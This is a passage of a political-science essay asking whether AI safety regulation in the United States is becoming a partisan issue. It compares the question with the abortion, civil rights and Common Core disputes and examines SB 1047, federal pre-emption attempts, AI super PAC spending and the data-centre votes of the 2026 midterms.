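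They call the area of policy that voters do not watch the "electoral blind spot". It resembles the quiet politics that Culpepper described, except that it benefits a party's groups, not only business. They concede that decisive tests of their theory are hard to find, partly because nominations are poorly documented.

David Karol's 2009 book *Party Position Change in American Politics* describes three ways parties change position. Sometimes a group already in the party changes its mind and the party follows, as when the Democrats moved away from free trade after American unions began to fear imports. Sometimes a new group joins and the party adopts its demands. Where no organised group cares much about an issue, leaders can change position to attract voters in general, but these positions are less stable because no group punishes a leader who abandons them.

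Together, these theories suggest why some expert disputes become partisan. When both coalitions have allies in both parties, a leader who takes a side offends part of their own party. If one coalition allies with the Democrats and the other with the Republicans, compromise becomes riskier than taking a side, because a politician who offends the coalition allied with their party may lose the next primary.

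### Abortion, from medical reform to party divide

In the early 1960s nearly every American state banned abortion unless the woman's life was in danger. Doctors and lawyers led the first campaign to change this. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, published a model law that would allow abortion in cases such as rape or a serious risk to health. California passed a similar law in 1967. Anthony Beilenson, a Democrat, sponsored it, and Ronald Reagan, the Republican governor, signed it.

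The Catholic Church led the opposition to abortion, and many Catholics were Democrats. In *From Personal to Partisan*, Karol and Chloe Thurston studied abortion votes in the California State Assembly, using information on legislators' backgrounds and districts. At first, legislators divided more by religious denomination than by party. The party divide came later, as the groups allied with each party changed.

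In 1973 the Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. During the 1970s feminist organisations became an important part of the Democratic alliance, and conservative activists recruited evangelical Protestants into the Republican one. By 1980 the Republican platform supported a constitutional amendment to protect "the right to life for unborn children", and the Democratic platform supported the Court's decision. Members of Congress took longer to divide along party lines. In 1982 the Republican senator Jesse Helms tried to have Congress declare that human life begins at conception, and two other Republicans, Bob Packwood and Lowell Weicker, led the filibuster against him.

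The best-known measurements come from Greg Adams's *Abortion* (1997), which tested issue evolution, a theory Edward Carmines and James Stimson developed to explain how the parties divided over race. In this theory, politicians in the two parties move apart, voters gradually notice, and some voters then change either their opinion or their party.

Adams examined 176 votes in the House and Senate between 1973 and 1994. *Abortion*, a page on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, summarises his finding that Democrats in both chambers became more supportive of legal abortion while Senate Republicans became less so. In the opinion surveys Adams also used, Republican voters were slightly more favourable to legal abortion than Democratic voters until the late 1980s. Voters therefore divided by party well after their representatives in Congress, and about 15 years after *Roe*. This order suggests that leaders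 influenced voters more than the reverse, though activists and churches were addressing both throughout.

Researchers disagree about how the parties in Congress changed on abortion. Adams found no clear trend of individual members switching sides, which implies that new members with different views replaced those who retired or lost. Karol and Thurston argue that changed incentives led some sitting politicians to change their positions, which can move a party much faster than replacing members. George H. W. Bush, for example, gave up his support for abortion rights after becoming Reagan's running mate in 1980, while the Democrats Al Gore and Richard Gephardt moved the other way before running for president. Both processes probably contributed.

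A partisan divide over AI safety might take a decade or more to develop if parties change mainly when new politicians replace old ones, but it could appear within an election or two if sitting politicians change their positions. The faster process seems more likely for AI, because most members of Congress have a short record on the issue and could change position with little embarrassment.

### Why losing coalitions look for another venue

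A coalition that keeps losing in one forum can take the issue to another. Courts, legislatures and referendums differ in who decides and what counts as a good argument. A plaintiff needs a persuasive legal claim but not a public majority, whereas a group with broad public support but few allies in office will do better in a referendum.

Both sides of the abortion dispute have done this repeatedly. Supporters of legal abortion were making little progress in most state legislatures when they won *Roe v. Wade* in the Supreme Court. Opponents then turned to Congress. They won a 1976 ban on using federal health funds to pay for most abortions, but could not get a constitutional amendment. They spent much of the following decades trying to change who sat on the courts. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* and returned the question to the states. That August, supporters of abortion rights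 won a referendum in Kansas by about 59 per cent to 41, although Trump had carried the state easily in 2020.

Some of these venues drew the parties further into the dispute. Presidents nominate federal judges and senators confirm them, so anyone who wanted different judges had to care which party held those offices. Referendums had the opposite effect, because the Kansas ballot showed the question without a candidate or party label. Opponents of AI data centres have also used referendums successfully. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026).

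The argument over AI safety has also moved between venues, mainly between the states and the federal government. Safety advocates found state legislatures easier to persuade than Congress, and much of the industry then asked federal politicians to take authority over the issue away from the states.

### SB 1047 in California

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) calls it "arguably the strictest AI regulation" in the United States at that point. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if their carelessness led to a catastrophe.

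The bill went through ten major revisions. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for advanced models and replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. This is roughly what the advocacy coalition framework would predict. Wiener's concessions on secondary matters won over a company that already accepted the principle of binding rules, but not companies that objected to a state setting such rules at all.

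Support for the bill did not divide along party lines. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and several other Democrats in California's congressional delegation opposed it, although a Democrat had written it and Democrats controlled the legislature that passed it. Elon Musk supported it a few weeks after endorsing Trump, as did the Hollywood actors' union. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had also endorsed Trump that summer, but their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill. In September Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based only on their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them.

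Democrats controlled the bill's fate in California, so the dispute could hardly have become a contest between the parties there. Still, it shows that in 2024 a politician's party was a poor guide to their position on AI safety.

OpenAI had argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate the most advanced models. California nevertheless passed a lighter law in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. By then the industry's allies in Washington had tried several times to block such laws.

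### The fight over pre-emption

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to keep a version of the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a five-year compromise and then abandoned it. Tennessee has many musicians and had recently passed a law against AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the ban, with Thom Tillis, a Republican, voting against it.

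The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters of pre-emption had nothing to gain from a losing vote to keep the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. But some Republicans did oppose the ban itself. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked Congress to drop it, and state officials of either party have a reason to defend state power.

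Republican leaders soon tried again. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language, which they hoped to add to the annual defence bill. When Congress left it out, Trump signed an executive order in December. Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. After losing twice in Congress, supporters of pre-emption had turned to the executive branch and the courts. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, objected that an order could not override his state's legislature.

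A bipartisan proposal followed on 4 June 2026, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill that would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the bill would also put some existing federal AI programmes into law.

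The draft offered each coalition something it wanted, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. Unions and consumer groups also objected, and a safety organisation told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Given the unions' ties to the Democratic Party, their opposition probably influenced House Democrats more than Trahan's name on the bill did.

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Pre-emption had become the AI issue on which the parties in Congress were most clearly opposed, though part of the disagreement was about how strong the federal rules replacing state laws should be. A Democrat who rejected a three-year freeze on state laws in exchange for audits might accept a longer one in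 exchange for licensing.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Both coalitions also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress, mainly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports from federal filings that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing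 the lawmakers who push them.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. It has the same structure, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that it did not use the money for elections.

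The networks copied their method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. The method does not require a group to join either party. Fairshake raised a large sum in advance, spent some of it on friendly candidates in both parties and used the rest to attack a few opponents, so that other politicians would hesitate to oppose it.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the writer Molly White's tracker. Other totals are higher because they include money that went elsewhere or remained unspent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leading figures, including gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays The Intercept's finding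 that the Leading the Future network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Money also went into state elections (Chenoweth, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026), which decide who will write the next state AI laws.

### The New York primary and the general election

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in the 12th District, where winning the primary practically guarantees the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

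Bawn and colleagues would have expected the money to go to a primary in a safe seat. However, the result did little for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The network had shown that sponsoring an AI law could bring millions of dollars in attacks. It had also made AI a campaign issue, and Bores later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

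Leading the Future became more cautious after that. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending by late October went to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had more than $20 million left at the end.

The table shows several of the closer races in which one of the networks or its allies took part. Sataua took most of the figures from federal filings. The Alabama, Colorado and North Carolina figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the money went to primaries.

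| Race | Candidate who benefited | Network | Approximate spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future and an allied data-centre group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
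| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer, Republican | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques, Republican | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First | $274,000 | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Public First, by opposing the Republican | $600,000 | Won |

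White puts the AI industry's spending for Graham lower, at nearly $4.1 million. By either figure, it was the industry's largest expenditure in a competitive general election race.

In Florida's 25th District, the network that wanted light regulation supported the Democrat, and the one that wanted stronger safeguards supported the Republican. Public First also helped more Republicans than Democrats in these races. Voters could not have worked out the parties' positions on AI from this spending.

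The results are weak evidence of whether the money worked. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so most Republicans in close races were likely to struggle whoever paid for their advertisements. Still, the results make the Campaign Legal Center's warning that corporations tend to get the policies they "bought and paid for" look too strong, at least for election spending on a subject that voters are watching. Lobbying and donations to an administration attract less attention and may work better.

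### Whether the two sides are settling in different parties

The two large networks were working in both parties in 2026. Their advertisements mostly avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Voters cannot learn which party supports regulating AI from advertisements that don't mention it.

Smaller groups did campaign on AI itself, and some sided with one party. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' record on AI in four states. Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, all of whom lost. Its Kansas advertisement gave viewers a clear party cue by promoting AI and warning that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers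 and activists, criticised politicians from both parties but backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat. Curi reports that El-Sayed wants a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence.

Some of the largest donors also have party ties. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, in 2025. The Campaign Legal Center found that the industry courted Trump's incoming administration before it turned to Congress. If Republican leaders come to depend on these donors while Democratic leaders listen to unions that oppose pre-emption, the two coalitions will align with different parties, even though each still donates to the other party.

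The safety coalition probably has more difficulty among Republicans. Public First supported some, but Singer and Marques lost, and Ricketts was already a senator with many other backers. The Democrats who won with help from safety groups include El-Sayed and Rutinel, who had sponsored an AI law in Colorado. Safety advocates will therefore have more vocal allies among Democrats than among Republicans in the next Congress, partly because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally.

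However, Blackburn and the Republican governors opposed pre-emption without prompting from Public First, and parents' groups and religious conservatives have their own reasons to want limits on AI. The history of the abortion debate suggests that such groups matter more than donors. Evangelical voters could decide Republican primaries, and politicians such as Bush changed position to suit them. If such a group made AI safety a condition of its support, Republican leaders would have a reason to keep the subject open. By the end of 2026 no group had done this nationally, so the coalitions were still working in both parties, but the one that favours regulation had firmer allies among the Democrats.

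## Party leaders and election campaigns

Donors in 2026 gave voters little idea which party wanted to regulate AI. Voters usually learn where parties stand from politicians, whose disagreements can take months or decades to spread to their supporters.

### How the parties divided over race

Carmines and Stimson developed the theory of issue evolution, which Adams tested on abortion, to explain how race became a partisan issue. They argue in *Issue Evolution* (1989) that many issues compete for limited attention. Politicians who keep losing on existing issues try new ones that might split the majority, but most of these attempts fail. When one succeeds, politicians divide first, as they did over abortion. Voters then start to like or dislike the parties because of this difference, and eventually change their opinions or their party loyalties so that the two match.

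In February 1964, about 80 per cent of House Republicans and 61 per cent of House Democrats voted for the Civil Rights Act. The Republican senator Barry Goldwater voted against it that June, and a month later his party nominated him for president against Lyndon Johnson, the Democrat who had signed it. Voters soon saw a difference between the parties. In a 1962 survey, 23 per cent of Americans thought Democrats were more likely to help Black people get fair treatment in jobs and housing, 21 per cent named Republicans, and most saw no difference. By late 1964, 60 per cent named Democrats and 7 per cent Republicans. Party loyalties changed much more slowly, and white southerners were still moving to the Republicans decades later.

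Carmines and Stimson had earlier distinguished easy issues from hard ones. People can respond to an easy issue by instinct, because it concerns what government should achieve and they have heard about it for years. Forming a view on a hard issue requires some knowledge of the means. Much of AI regulation is hard. Few people have an instinct about how much computing power should trigger a safety audit, but most can say at once whether they want a data centre near their home.

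### Whether voters follow politicians

During a campaign, people's opinions on a prominent issue usually come to match their votes more closely. Some people may switch candidates because of the issue, while others may keep their candidate and change their opinion. Researchers can't distinguish between these two explanations using a single poll.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times, to test whether voters choose politicians based on an issue or adopt the views of politicians they already support. If an issue changes votes, people's opinions in the first interview should predict who later switches candidates. If voters follow politicians, their initial choice of candidate should predict who later changes their opinion.

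In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their contributions to Social Security, the federal pension scheme, in the stock market. Al Gore opposed the idea. People's opinions on it came to match their votes more closely, mainly because those who learned where the candidates stood adopted the position of the one they already preferred. In a 2009 article, Lenz re-examined four cases in which other researchers thought campaigns or news coverage had made people vote on an issue, and found little evidence that they had. Voters did respond to politicians' performance, such as how well the economy was doing.

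Opinion can shift a lot when a leader changes. In *Washington Post*–ABC News polls, 22 per cent of Republicans supported missile strikes on Syria in 2013, when Barack Obama proposed them, and 86 per cent did in 2017, after Trump had ordered some. Democratic support was 38 per cent in 2013 and 37 per cent in 2017. The 2017 strike was limited and had already taken place, which may account for part of the Republican change, but the same circumstances barely affected Democratic support.

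Experiments give firmer evidence about causation. In one experiment summarised by the research network EGAP, politicians sent letters to voters who disagreed with them. A letter that only stated the politician's position made voters significantly more likely to support a policy they had previously opposed, but the researchers found no such effect from a long justification. They also found little evidence that voters punished politicians for disagreeing with them.

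Something similar happened in Denmark, outside an experimental setting. Researchers interviewed the same people five times around two sudden reversals of party policy on welfare. PoliSciData's *Danish Voters Flip Policy Views Instantly as Party Stances Change* reports that people's opinions changed immediately and substantially, sometimes contradicting their earlier views.

But voters do not always follow party leaders. *Which Parties Can Lead Opinion?* suggests that a governing party may have less influence because it has to compromise and sometimes fails, which makes its reputation less clear. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman found in 2006 that Americans who knew the parties differed on an issue and cared strongly about it were more likely to change their party to fit their opinion. *Follow the (ISSUE) Leader?* (2019) notes that researchers disagree about Lenz's work. On AI, politicians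 may find it harder to sway people who fear for their jobs than to shape opinion on technical details.

### Why parties campaign on their differences

Leaders also decide which of their positions to talk about. In *The politics of polarization*, Dragu and Fan model an election in which parties seek votes by raising the salience of issues. They find that parties promote issues on which they differ, even if most voters agree about them, but have no incentive to promote an issue on which the parties agree, even if it divides voters.

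A simplified calculation shows the logic. For any one voter and any one issue:

advantage of party A = salience × (distance from party B − distance from party A)

Distance here means how far the voter's opinion is from the party's position. If both parties hold the same position, they are equally distant from every voter, so neither gains when the issue becomes more salient. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of voters want companies to test AI models before releasing them, and that party A agrees but party B does not. Extra publicity helps A with those 80 per cent, so A will campaign on the issue even though it hardly divides the public.

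Party B can respond by changing the subject or by adopting Party A's position, which removes A's advantage. The same reasoning explains how a policy that most people want can stay out of an election. If both parties oppose it, neither gains by mentioning it.

### The Common Core school standards

American states set their own school standards, but in 2009 their governors and education chiefs began writing a shared set for English and mathematics. They published the Common Core standards in June 2010, and within about two years 45 states had adopted them, including many with Republican governors. Education officials did most of the work, and few parents had heard of the standards.

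The Obama administration did not write the Common Core standards, but it gave states that adopted them an advantage in competing for $4.35 billion in education grants. It also paid for new tests based on them, and President Obama claimed some credit in his speeches. Conservative activists began calling the standards "Obamacore". In April 2013 the Republican National Committee condemned them as federal overreach. Indiana withdrew in March 2014. That summer, Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, who had once supported the standards, sued the federal government over them. By 2015, Republican presidential candidates were "quick to pummel the standards", as the liberal news site ThinkProgress put it.

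The journal Education Next has repeatedly asked Americans about the standards. A note in its *EdStat* series reports no discernible difference in support between Republicans and Democrats in 2012. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who favoured the standards in later years.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57% | 64% | 7 points |
| 2014 | 43% | 63% | 20 points |
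| 2017 | 32% | 49% | 17 points |
| 2018 | 38% | 52% | 14 points |

Most of the partisan gap over the Common Core opened between 2013 and 2014. Education Next's *Support for Common Core Slips, But Majority of Public Still In Favor* (2014) shows that Republican support fell by 14 points in that period while Democratic support barely changed. Democratic support fell later, perhaps because support among teachers had dropped from 76 to 46 per cent over the same period. Teachers' unions complained that schools were introducing the standards too quickly and using the tests to judge staff. This dispute within the Democratic alliance narrowed the partisan gap slightly.

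Education Next also tested the effect of the name by asking a random half of respondents about the Common Core and the other half about "standards for reading and math that are the same across the states" (Education Week, 2014). Without the name, support rose from 53 to 68 per cent, and Republicans and Democrats gave virtually the same answers. In 2017, removing the name raised support by 12 points among Democrats, to 61 per cent, and by 32 points among Republicans, to 64 per cent, according to another note in Education Next's *EdStat* series.

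The name reduced support by 20 points more among Republicans than among Democrats. If it had only reminded people of a badly run programme, support should have fallen by roughly the same amount in both parties. The most likely reason for the difference is that Republicans had learned to associate the name with Obama, though it may also have reminded them of federal interference, which many of them disliked whoever was president.

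Other changes in wording mattered too. A 2014 poll by PDK and Gallup found 33 per cent in favour of the Common Core, compared with Education Next's 53 per cent. WFSU (2014), a public broadcaster in Florida, pointed out that Education Next's question mentioned holding schools accountable, an idea Americans like. In 2015, Education Next separated the effect of the name from that of the accountability sentence among Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Republicans hate the words ‘Common Core’ more than they hate education standards* (2015) reports 30 per cent support with a plain description of the Common Core. Education World reports that support rose to 37 per cent when the pollsters added the sentence about accountability, and to 50 per cent when they kept that sentence but dropped the name. Dropping the name therefore made nearly twice as much difference as adding the sentence.

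AI safety could acquire a name that ties it to a party leader. Republicans who favour testing a dangerous model before release might oppose the same test if it were part of a programme they associate with a Democratic president.

### Whether leaders were following someone else

Politicians may only say what their supporters already think. If so, parties divide because their voters have divided, and leaders do little to cause the split.

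The Common Core case partly answers this objection. In 2013, the Republican National Committee condemned the standards even though 57 per cent of Republicans still supported them. The committee's members were evidently following conservative activists and some parents rather than the average Republican voter. These activists and parents had been campaigning against the standards before most national politicians took notice, and they were far more likely than the average Republican to vote in a primary.

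The parties may have divided over race in a similar order. Eric Schickler's *Racial Realignment* (2016) disputes Carmines and Stimson's emphasis on the national leaders of the 1960s. It shows that unions, Black voters and civil rights groups had been pushing northern Democrats to support civil rights since the 1930s, and that state parties moved well before presidential candidates did. By this account, Johnson and Goldwater made an existing division visible to the whole country.

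The objection is therefore right about activists but weaker about ordinary voters, since the letter experiment and the Danish reversals show that politicians can change opinion as well as reflect it. Activists often seem to persuade leaders, who then persuade the many supporters who had no firm view, so it matters which Republicans become most active on AI.

### Two presidents on AI

President Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term, in 2019 and 2020, and neither caused much party conflict. In October 2023 President Biden signed a much longer one. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about the models' training and to share the results of safety tests. It also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

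In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That complaint applied more to the order's provisions on discrimination than to those on dangerous models, but the promised repeal covered both. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The repeal resembles the early stage of the Common Core dispute. In both cases, Republicans rejected a technical programme partly because of who was behind it. Republican voters did not follow their leaders as far as they had on Common Core. The autumn 2026 polls described earlier still found large majorities for safety standards. Most Americans had probably never heard of Biden's order, and no nickname for it caught on.

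Trump's position had not changed when Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted a new round of warnings. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, the president blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." By then the heads of several leading American AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace. Later that month Trump signed voluntary commitments with developers, so he accepted some precautions as long as they were not compulsory.

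### Leaders in Congress after the warnings

David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down if they thought AI was moving too fast, and did not need Washington to force their competitors to do the same. This is a good debating point, but it leaves out each company's main difficulty, which is that it may fall behind if it slows down alone.

Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's argument and rejected an emergency moratorium. He said on NBC that he would call the House back to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main companies to meet first. His position leaves more room for a later law than Trump's, because he objected to acting too early and did not deny that there was a danger.

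Democrats agreed that the issue was urgent but had no common policy. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had the most far-reaching proposal. Besides imposing the ban and the pause, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and *Reason* argued in November that this would make some existing AI illegal. That month Casar named a narrower aim for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen took a more conventional approach, asking OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

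Basu also reports that former President Obama was privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority. He could help his party settle on a policy, but if he campaigned for it publicly, Republicans might turn against AI safety as they did against the Common Core. The research on party cues in climate news is another reason to expect this backlash.

Several Republicans departed from their president:

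- Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said that Dario Amodei's essay had convinced him "we must slow down development".
- Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's existential risk.
- John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

Thune's bill matters most for whether the issue becomes partisan, because he was one of the three most powerful Republicans in Washington. A Republican voter who listened to Trump, Johnson and Thune that September would have heard three somewhat different messages. In Michigan, Rogers and his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, both wanted to restrain AI, though El-Sayed went further, so voters could not choose between speed and caution by choosing a party.

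Elections also gave Democrats a reason to refuse a compromise. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim thought a federal AI bill was worth passing, but reported that House Democrats opposed it because they were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms. House Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical of the bill too.

### Where members of Congress differed most

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. The parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, jobs and the economy, and national security, but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

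Averages can hide differences among members, and many members had said little about AI safety by late 2026, which would tend to bring the two parties' scores closer together. Even so, the contrast is large enough to suggest that party predicted a politician's view of data centers much better than it predicted their view of AI safety at that time.

Democrats campaigned on data centres, as one would expect from Dragu and Fan's model. Trump made this easier in August, when he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Most Republican voters did not want one nearby either, so Democrats could attack him on an issue where much of his own party disagreed with him.

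### Technology in campaign advertising

The fullest count of the advertisements is in *The AI Election* (2026), a report by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation of large technology companies. The group searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts and the advertising libraries of Meta and Google between 1 July and 30 October. It found what it calls "tech accountability" messages from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns, across 136 races for Congress or governor. The group says that Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

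The count covers much more than AI safety. Its search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", so an advertisement about children's use of social media would be counted. The group also has an interest in showing that its cause wins elections. But the group could not search streaming television and probably missed some advertisements.

Tech Oversight puts the cost at about $60 million, while Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million against data centres alone. According to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), congressional candidates raised $3.33 billion and outside groups spent another $3.69 billion. Even the higher estimate is only about 2 per cent of those two totals combined.

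Most of the messages linked technology companies to living costs or corruption. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centres for rising bills. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Senator Graham "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. Brown also called him "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Husted had sponsored a bill to stop data centres from raising household electricity costs, which would have brought Republicans closer to the Democrats' position, but it failed to pass. Andrews and Brown won.

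Tech Oversight found some candidates who warned about the dangers of AI itself, but they were exceptions. Fundraising emails followed a similar pattern. Hashim's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* cites an analysis by Andy Hall, who found that only 0.7 per cent of Democratic fundraising emails were substantively about AI, though the number was growing fast. Emails that discussed AI most often presented it as a tool of money and corruption.

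Candidates who attack AI companies may not want the rules that safety advocates want. In *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim writes that safety advocates opposed progressives who gave little weight to existential risk in primaries in North Carolina and California.

### The local votes on data centres

On 3 November, 40 local ballot contests went against data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited construction or expressed opposition to it, and rejected 13 proposals that would have allowed or helped it. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review for large developments.

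Ohio held 21 of the votes on data centres and Illinois seven. Places that held these votes usually had a project nearby or feared one, so the results can't be generalised to the whole country. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, which suggests that opposition in the state extended beyond the places that voted.

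In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that Democrats and Republicans did not vote very differently in the places that passed restrictions on data centres, even though the issue divided the parties in Congress. This suggests that supporters do not always follow their leaders, since Trump's enthusiasm should otherwise have produced more Republican votes for construction. Leaders may have less influence over voters' views on buildings they can see than on standards they have never read.

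Some politicians followed voters' views on data centres. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, both became more sceptical of them as the election approached, though Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

### Whether AI decided the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress by unusually large margins. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, with candidates who strongly opposed data centres.

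Chow wrote that anger over data centres helped fuel the Democratic victories, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) made the same case. Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) also gave the issue some credit, pointing to a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd District.

Polls seem to contradict one another on how much AI and data centres mattered to voters. In an NBC News poll in October, 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. After the election Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, found that only 1 per cent said AI had driven their vote, which put it last on his list. Yet Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that most voters in the exit polls called data centres a crucial or major factor.

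Differences between the questions explain much of this. Someone who must choose a single issue will usually choose prices or the president. If a pollster asks about data centres separately, the same person can also call them a major factor, especially if they think data centres raise prices. The exit polls show that people cared about data centres, but they cannot show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

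Most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still mostly voted Republican. Lenz's research would predict this, since people kept their party even when they disagreed with its leader on an issue.

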